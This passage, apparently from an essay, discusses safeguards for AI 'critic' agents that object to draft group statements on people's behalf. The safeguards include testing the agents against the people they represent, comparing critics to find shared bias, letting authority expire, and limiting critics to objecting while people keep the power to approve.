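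Some of these problems have practical remedies. Fell suggests restricting agents to subjects where tests have shown that they match the person well, and presenting them as well-informed advisers, not copies of the person. A developer could also test each critic on draft statements that the person it represents hasn't discussed with it, then show her its answers alongside her own. She should also see how everyone else's critics answered, because a shared bias shows up only when the critics are compared. The critic should be able to answer "I don't know", and its authority should expire after a set time.

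The permission could also be narrower than what most participants were willing to give. The daughter might let her critic object to any draft about family decisions, provided that she receives a copy of each objection, but reserve the right to approve drafts for herself. A mistaken objection would take a few minutes of the drafters' time and she could withdraw it, but a mistaken approval might make the sentence final before she had read it.
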